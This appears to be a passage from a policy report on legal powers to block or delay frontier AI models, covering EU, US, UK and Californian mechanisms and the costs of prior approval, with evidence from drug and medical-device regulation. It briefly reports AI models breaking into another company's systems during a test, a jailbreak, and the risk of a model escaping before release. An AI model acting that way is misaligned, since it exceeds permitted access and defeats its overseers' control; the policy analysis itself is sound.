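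The Commission must state its grounds for a restriction and, except in urgent cases, give the developer at least ten working days to respond. The EU's courts can annul the restriction, but a legal challenge does not automatically suspend it. The Act sets no maximum length for a restriction, so a developer that thinks the danger has passed has to persuade the Commission or a court to end it.

These powers are weakest before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and a developer in that position could argue that the Commission had no authority over the test.

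### Three weeks in June

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It told officials to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes the final decision, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

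The order asked developers to cooperate. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, explains that a developer may ask whether its model is covered and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. An analysis on the legal site Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

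Ten days later the government used an existing export control statute. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. Officials use these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without making a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or making them available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

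Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The export control might have allowed Americans to keep using them, but a company with many customers can't easily tell which customers are foreign. The control therefore worked much like an order to withdraw the product.

The reason for the order is uncertain. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes it to Amazon's apparent report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and says the decision was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

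In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic supply specific trusted partners. The same week, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI seems to have agreed under pressure, without a formal order.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, and Bove (2026) described a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. But Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, could not establish which changes or assurances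 had satisfied officials. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government blocked a dangerous model until Anthropic fixed it or wrongly blocked a safe one.

### A licence without a licensing law

The framework for early access was due by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*.

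A developer's lawyers can tell its chief executive that the order doesn't require the company to show the government a new model. But they also have to say that the Commerce Department switched off a competitor's best models with one letter and could do the same to the company's own models the day after launch. Most chief executives would then ask the government before launching and wait for an answer, much as they would under a licensing law.

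A licensing law still differs from the American practice because it makes releasing a model without permission illegal, so the government can block a release by not replying. Under the American practice, the developer may release the model unless officials act to stop it. The evidence is also limited to one withdrawal and one restricted launch. But the legal difference probably matters little to a company whose customers would leave if the model disappeared.

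A licensing law would normally contain four things that the American practice lacks or has only in part.

The first is published criteria. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a developer that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments. Two months earlier, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) pressed the administration on its secrecy. Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train models to pass published tests, and attackers could learn from the tests what the government fears most. But officials could say what kinds of ability count, who decides, and how long a decision takes without revealing any test questions.

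Deadlines only partly limit how long the government can keep a model off the market. The 30-day limit applies only to early access. Export officials are supposed to resolve a licence application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but a rival could release a better model in that time. An is-informed letter has no built-in expiry date.

The government also did not publish its reasons for imposing or lifting the controls. It may have explained them privately to Anthropic, but other developers could not learn from the case what to fix before their own launches.

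An appeal by Anthropic would have been awkward. The export control statute exempts most decisions from the law American courts ordinarily use to review government agencies, though a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. Appeals inside the department go to the under secretary, Kessler, so Anthropic would have had to ask him to overrule his superior, Lutnick.

Hendrix (2026) wrote in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published the day after the order, that the order showed a need for a more stable regulatory system. Anthropic, which had lost the use of its models, was among those proposing such a system.

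### Anthropic's two proposals

The first proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, came in June. It would let governments "block or deter" the release of any model that carried a serious danger of catastrophe, but it also warns against overly broad powers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

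In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) gives the first threshold as "at least 50". The Commerce Department would apply for a court order, and a judge in Washington, DC, would decide. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that the order could cover use as well as release, so the government could also act against a model already on sale. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports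 that a company spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies".

Much depends on how a judge interprets "imminent". Suppose evaluators estimate a 2 per cent chance that somebody will use a new model within two years to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 lives, 40 times the number in the draft. But if nobody is known to be planning an attack, a judge could reasonably find that no deaths are imminent. By the time deaths are imminent, the attacker may no longer need the model.

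The standard of proof matters just as much. If the Commerce Department has to show that the deaths will more likely than not occur, a 2 per cent risk can never justify an order, however many people might die. If it has to show only that a serious risk more likely than not exists, the same evidence might be enough. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects the bill's success to depend on details such as the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply for an order. He welcomes a test that a court can enforce, but notes that companies writing their own rules tend to set standards they can meet.

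One advantage of a high bar is that it makes a pretext harder to invent, which matters because few judges can assess a dispute about a model's abilities without help. Under such a bar, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge in June that the reported jailbreak could soon lead to, say, a billion-dollar cyberattack. It might have succeeded, but Anthropic could at least have seen the evidence and answered it.

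### Stopping a training run

Dario Amodei's November essay goes further than the draft bill. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses its five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, though he opposes a general pause.

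A power to block training would also address the risk that a model is stolen or escapes before release. But officials would have to decide on weaker evidence, because there is no model to examine before training starts. They would have only the size of the planned run, the previous model's test results and the state of the company's safeguards. A judge required to find that an untrained model imminently threatened more than 50 people could almost never do so.

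A law on training would therefore need another trigger. It could forbid training runs above a certain size until the developer shows that its security meets a published standard and that it has fixed the faults found in its last model. An inspector can check both conditions without predicting how many people an unfinished model might kill.

### Proposals in Britain and California

Britain has expert testers but no equivalent power. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the AI Security Institute but stresses that it is not a regulator. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily and do not have to show it a new model before release. If the institute judges a model unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer does not have to delay the release.

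The committee lists ten gaps in British law and wants the government to close them all. One is the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. Others concern access to models, controls on training and internal use, evidence of safety before release, and irreversible releases. The committee believes the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. In Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the statute would set the level of harm and a judge would apply it.

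A minister can weigh considerations that no statute lists, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly. A judge is harder to pressure and has to give reasons, but can rule only on cases that come to court. The committee identifies the lack of legal definitions of acceptable harm as a gap, so ministers as well as judges would need a standard to work from.

California's AB 1, a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would assign evaluators to frontier developers and let a state office issue emergency orders. According to Novara Media, Anthropic's draft would limit what states may do. If both became law, the courts might have to decide how much of this power California kept.

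| Power or proposal | Who decides | What justifies a block | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Breach of the Act, or a serious systemic risk | Availability in the EU |
| US export-control letter (used in June 2026) | Commerce Department | A national security judgement in each case | Exports and access by foreign persons |
| Anthropic's June framework | Government | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Deployment |
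| Anthropic's October draft bill | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release or use |
| Amodei's November plan | Government | Risky training | Training |
| House of Commons committee | Government, answerable to Parliament | Thresholds that the law still has to define | Deployment |

Under any of these proposals, the government would still need to act quickly in an emergency. If criminals start using a model already on sale to shut down hospitals, a hearing in three weeks is too late. As with a committee chair's emergency suspension, an official could stop the model at once, and the order would lapse within days unless a judge confirmed it.

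### Use of the power against political opponents

A government could use the power to block a model to punish a company it dislikes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a later administration will use any regulatory choke point, however well designed, as a political tool. It prefers the current practice, in which developers voluntarily let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done since 2024.

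Anthropic's dealings with the administration lend the worry some support. In early March 2026, after a contract dispute, the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk, which restricted its business with the military and military contractors. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* notes that the department used two statutes meant for adversaries and saboteurs. The export-control letter followed three months later. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

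But the events of June also weaken the institute's conclusion. The administration stopped Anthropic's models without a licensing law by using export controls, an older power with fewer limits. If Congress doesn't pass a law on blocking models, officials will still have that power. Congress could give them a narrower one and forbid them to use export controls as a substitute. A new law without that prohibition might make things worse, because an official who lost in court could still block the model with another export-control letter.

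Courts can be an effective check when they have jurisdiction. Anthropic challenged the March designations, and Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction against one of them. But even a quick victory may come too late for a company that depends on one product if that product is off the market during the case. This is a reason to require the government to win in court before a long block begins, as Anthropic's draft would, rather than leave the company to sue afterwards.

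American free speech law offers a template. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must either license a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must decide promptly. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing of them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The *Freedman* rules would supply deadlines and a court hearing, two of the things missing in June.

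Officials can also abuse the power by not using it. If only the Commerce Department may apply for a blocking order, a company with friends in the White House can release a dangerous model without a judge reviewing it. Congress could let a second body, such as a group of state attorneys general, apply for an order. That would lead to more cases with weak evidence, some of them politically motivated, but the judge could dismiss those.

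### Published models and foreign developers

The Commission could order a developer to recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. But Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has no control over copies already published.

The American framework's other gap is foreign developers. It excludes open models and relies on companies to cooperate, which Chinese laboratories have little reason to do. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. The problem is worse for Britain. The Commons committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading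 models, and that cheap open-weight models from China are likely to spread through the economy.

A government can still act before publication if the developer is within its jurisdiction. It could require stricter review for a release that cannot be undone than for one through a programming interface, which the developer can switch off. In the United States, such a rule might face trouble in court. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

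A large market also gives a government some power over foreign companies. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine the developer or exclude it from the market. These penalties work on a company that has European customers to lose, but not on a laboratory that releases its weights for free and has no European business.

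Khawam argues that export controls can still work on published models if officials apply them in the right places. The largest models need expensive clusters of chips, so most users rent access from a cloud company. A government could order cloud companies in its territory to stop hosting a model, which would end most ordinary use. A determined criminal group or a foreign state with its own chips could still run the model, and those may be the users the government fears most.

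An order blocking a model can give defenders time to prepare even if it doesn't bind foreign laboratories. Suppose a new closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and open models reach the same level six months later. Holding the closed model back gives hospitals up to six months to repair their systems before anyone can download an equivalent. They would need to use that time for repairs, ideally with the blocked model's help; otherwise the order would only postpone the attacks. The trusted-partner arrangements of June could serve this purpose if the partners included the people who maintain such systems.

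The longer-term reply is an agreement between governments. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Under such a convention, the United States and China could each promise to block models from their own developers on shared criteria, and to tell the other members when they had done so, without giving foreigners a veto. Checking that promise would be difficult, because a laboratory can train and use a model without releasing it, and each government would have reasons to keep its best models secret.

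## Does prior approval slow innovation too much?

Critics of prior approval argue that it delays beneficial systems, that reviewers reject some systems they should approve, that small firms can't afford the process, and that rivals who face no review pull ahead. Each complaint may apply to some schemes but not others. A simple calculation helps weigh these losses against the harm that review prevents.

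### When review pays

Suppose a regulator reviews every system of a certain kind before release. Let p be the chance that a system is dangerous, s the share of dangerous systems that review catches, and H the harm that one of them would do. On the other side, D is the cost of the delay, f is the share of safe systems that reviewers wrongly block, and L is the benefit lost each time they do. Review pays if

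p × s × H > D + (1 − p) × f × L

An example with invented numbers shows how the answer depends on the size of the harm. If 2 per cent of systems are dangerous, each would do $2 billion of harm, and review catches 60 per cent of them, the expected gain from reviewing one system is 0.02 × 0.6 × $2 billion = $24 million. If the delay costs $15 million and reviewers wrongly block 5 per cent of safe systems, losing $100 million each time, the expected cost is $15 million + 0.98 × 0.05 × $100 million = $19.9 million, so review is narrowly worthwhile. If the harm is $1 billion, the gain falls to $12 million and review costs more than it saves. Review breaks even when the harm is about $1.66 billion.

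The cost of delay is the easiest of these quantities to estimate because a company knows roughly what it earns in a month, although it doesn't know what its customers lose by waiting. A regulator could measure s and f by submitting invented applications, like GAO's fake device. For a triage tool, recall records and hospital data give some idea of p and H. Frontier models have no such record, and two careful people could disagree about H by a factor of a hundred. They could use the formula to identify that disagreement, but not to resolve it.

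A count of refusals omits two opposing effects of prior approval. As with research ethics boards, some applicants may fix faults before they apply. Others may abandon a useful project because approval looks too expensive.

### American drugs after 1962

The best-known evidence on abandoned projects comes from medicine. Until 1962, an American company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. A law passed that year, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, also required proof that the drug worked. It removed the time limit and let the FDA regulate trials on patients.

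Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the number would have fallen without the 1962 law, he built a model from the earlier years, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already introduced. It predicted about 41 new compounds a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. A comparison with Britain supported this conclusion, as the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71.

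Peltzman estimated the lost benefits at $300–400 million a year, plus about $50 million because established drugs faced less price competition. The law saved patients at most $100–150 million a year on ineffective drugs, and he thought the true saving was less than half of that. By his estimates, the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on Americans' drug spending.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) soon published a critique of the study in the same journal. Some weaknesses are visible in Peltzman's paper itself. The model rests on 15 yearly figures, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that drop, but the industry may also have been running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide probably also made companies and doctors more cautious, regardless of the law. The paper does not count injuries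 that the law prevented, because Peltzman dealt with safety elsewhere.

One of his own checks also supports the law more strongly than he acknowledged. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or no better than something cheaper, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He did not consider the difference statistically significant, though a gap that large would arise by chance only about 7 per cent of the time. The share of poor drugs fell by about half, which is roughly what the law was meant to achieve. The 1962 law probably caused a good part of the fall in new drugs, but it is less certain that patients lost overall.

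Fast approval matters most when people are dying for lack of a product. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economics paper, concludes that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccines still went through large trials, so this supports quicker review rather than no review.

The standard of proof can also vary with what is at stake. Regulators usually accept a drug trial only if an ineffective drug would have had no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so well. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used American data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. In the working-paper version, the best threshold was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer.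 On these estimates, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

By the same reasoning, software that reads X-rays should face an easier test in a region with no radiologists than in a city with plenty. The reasoning does not apply as well to frontier models, because the people a misused model might harm have not agreed to the risk, whereas a patient with pancreatic cancer can choose to accept the risk of a doubtful drug.

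### Waiting for a certificate in Europe

The EU's medical device rules are the closest thing to a large trial of outside certification. Under the old rules, European patients often got new devices several years before Americans did, sometimes on too little evidence. After scandals such as the one over PIP breast implants, the EU adopted stricter rules in 2017 and began applying them to most devices in 2021.

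The EU soon ran short of assessors. Medical devices already on sale needed new certificates, and the notified bodies that issue them needed new authorisation, which took an average of 1,041 days. To avoid device shortages, the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. It has since postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, partly because of a shortage of assessors.

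There are now enough assessors for most devices, but certification is still slow. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 52 of these assessors, known as notified bodies. Of those that had issued a certificate covering both a product and its maker's quality system, about half said it takes 13 to 18 months from the signed contract, and another 31 per cent said 19 to 24 months. Makers are partly responsible, since only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the applications they receive are complete.

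Wrongful refusal looks like a much smaller problem. By February 2026 the notified bodies had received 32,898 applications, including requests to change existing certificates, and refused 989, or about 3 per cent. The most common reasons were incomplete applications and products outside the assessor's authorised field. In either case the maker can apply again. The survey does not cover useful devices whose makers never applied.

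Certification is expensive. Manufacturers surveyed for the European Commission put the average cost of a first quality-system certificate at about €640,000, including staff time and documents. Large companies spent much more per certificate than small ones, but the data were insufficient to compare how heavy the burden was for each.

Companies have also withdrawn products. *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had reduced their range. In a 2024 industry survey, only 52 per cent of makers intended to transfer their devices for rare conditions to the new rules, and 29 per cent planned to transfer none. Makers also drop old products because they sell badly, and the Commission could not work out how much the rules alone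 had reduced supply.

Some of the evidence for a decline in innovation is weaker than it looks. RAPS reports that growth in certificates slowed from a doubling in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2025, but the absolute increases were nearly the same, at 5,565 and 5,161. Patents granted for medical devices rose by 29.5 per cent between 2017 and 2024. In a survey in RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026), only 11 per cent of respondents expected the rules to support innovation significantly over the next five to ten years. However, a rule that doesn't support innovation can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough injuries.

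Nobody has counted those injuries. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) credits the rules with stronger safety requirements but calls the costs disproportionate, especially for small firms and makers of niche devices. No major scandal has occurred since the rules took effect, but many devices on the market are still approved under the old ones. The costs to the EU are therefore high and fairly well documented, but the gain in safety is unknown.

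### Rules that favour large firms

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture", by which he means using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Sacks also compared an AI regulator to the American offices that license drivers and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

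Sacks had made similar charges before Amodei's latest proposals. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him on a "doomer industrial complex". But some supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking no regulation is needed, yet doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

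Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a threshold. For frontier models this is a good answer, whatever Anthropic's motives, because a start-up with $5 million in revenue would have nothing to file. But as training gets cheaper, a small company may build a dangerous model, and a firm just below the threshold has a reason to stay there.

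An exemption by size makes little sense for critical applications. If a triage tool leaves a patient with sepsis in the waiting room, the harm to her is the same even if the vendor has only 12 employees. Small vendors would therefore have to go through the same review as large ones. The European device rules support Sacks's concern about the cost of this, but they are not evidence that large firms designed them to burden small ones. Even Peltzman, who thought the 1962 drug law harmed consumers, found it hard to explain as a way of helping producers form a cartel.

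Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they must obey many rules. Large chains probably comply more easily, but diners still have plenty of choice. The comparison is less reassuring about prior approval, because a new restaurant does not have to wait 18 months for permission to open.

### Rivals who face no review

Sacks also argues that approval would handicap the United States because China will not adopt the same constraints. He gave a similar warning in June, when the government was restricting models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported then that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity, and that use of Chinese open models had surged. Users were also trying to cut costs, so the surge is poor evidence that the restrictions drove them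 away from American models.

How far prior approval sets a country back depends on which stage of the work it delays. Suppose a developer must wait 30 days before releasing each model but can continue its research in the meantime. Customers get every model a month late, but the delays do not accumulate, so the developer's lead in products shrinks by only one month in total.

If the developer instead has to wait before using a model to help build the next one, as Amodei proposes, the delays can add up. With a new generation every six months, a 60-day wait might stretch the cycle to eight months. Over two years, the developer would then produce three generations instead of four and lose a six-month lead over a rival that didn't have to wait. The loss would be smaller if researchers found other useful work during the wait. This is a serious argument for getting rivals to agree to the same rule,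 or at least for keeping the wait short until they do.

China also regulates AI. It requires ethics review of some AI research, and Kahn notes that its rules on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. For critical applications, the argument from competition is weak regardless of China's rules, because a Chinese triage tool would need the same certificate as an American one before an American hospital could use it. American vendors would therefore be at no disadvantage in their home market.

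Companies can choose where to launch first, and European device makers say they increasingly start in the United States, where they find approval faster and more predictable. But the FDA also reviews many devices before sale, so these makers are avoiding slow, uncertain review more than review itself. AI investors made a similar distinction in June. Mark Pincus, for example, told Axios he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

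### Approval as a reason to buy

Supporters say trusted approval can speed adoption. If a hospital trusts a certificate, it can shorten its own tests, and patients may object less to software that somebody independent has examined. Amodei himself calls the public's hostility to AI a "crisis of trust", although he thinks companies will win people back by delivering real benefits.

The evidence for faster adoption is weak. If proof that drugs work had made cautious buyers bolder, American hospitals should have adopted new drugs more quickly after a 1962 law required that proof, but Peltzman's figures show no such increase. Before the law, new drugs averaged 5.6 per cent of hospital sales in their class a year after introduction. After it, they averaged 4.9 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Before 1962, that share doubled over the next three years, so hospitals seem to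 have learned from experience without the additional proof.

It is plausible but unproven that certification increases adoption in general. Certificates clearly help sales when a buyer or another country requires one, and some countries outside the EU rely on its device certificates. But European device certificates have not won much trust. In the Commission's public consultation, fewer than one in five respondents thought the new device rules contributed significantly to trust in the system, although people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Epic's sepsis alarm also spread to hundreds of American hospitals without any approval.

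### Making review faster and cheaper

In the invented example, review was not worth its cost when the harm was $1 billion. If the regulator could cut the cost of delay from $15 million to $5 million, the total cost would fall to $9.9 million, less than the gain of $12 million. Speeding up review can therefore make it worthwhile for more systems.

Reviewing low-risk systems lightly, or not at all, would probably save the most time. The risk tiers need regular revision. The EU's medical device law lists well-established technologies that can skip some requirements, but the list has only 12 entries, and the Commission had not added any by late 2025. Reviewers also need the power to move a product to a higher tier if its maker has understated the risk.

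Deadlines protect applicants from endless review. The consultancy I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists new maximum times for notified bodies: 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 for the quality-system audit, 90 for the technical file and 20 for the decision. Even if the stages run one after another, the limits total 260 days, well below the usual 13 to 18 months. The limits will shorten reviews less if most files still arrive incomplete. Deadlines may also make reviewers hurry. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than others, though the agency disputed the analysis.

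Supervised trials, like California's staged permits for self-driving cars, let some people benefit before full approval, but they don't suit a model whose weights anyone could copy during the trial. They also need to be part of the normal procedure, because relying on exemptions can multiply the paperwork. European authorities have granted about 750 national exemptions for medical devices that patients needed before certification was complete, often several for the same device in different countries.

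Public money would help small firms most if it paid for evidence. In the Commission's surveys, the notified body's fee for a first quality-system certificate averaged about €43,000, roughly 7 per cent of what makers reported spending in total. A subsidy for the fee alone would leave firms to cover the other 93 per cent. A health ministry could instead collect records from 20 hospitals, pay doctors to judge them, and let every vendor's tool be tested on the same patients. It would have to keep the records secret, or vendors would train their tools on them.

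Some firms pay for the same assessment in several countries. Recognising a foreign certificate avoids this, and Casus Consulting's *November news* (2025) reports that Britain's regulator plans to accept the EU's CE mark on medical devices indefinitely. But one assessor's mistake then affects patients in more countries, so a government that accepts foreign certificates should keep its own power to suspend a product. Recognition also can't replace a hospital's own check of a tool tuned to its patients.
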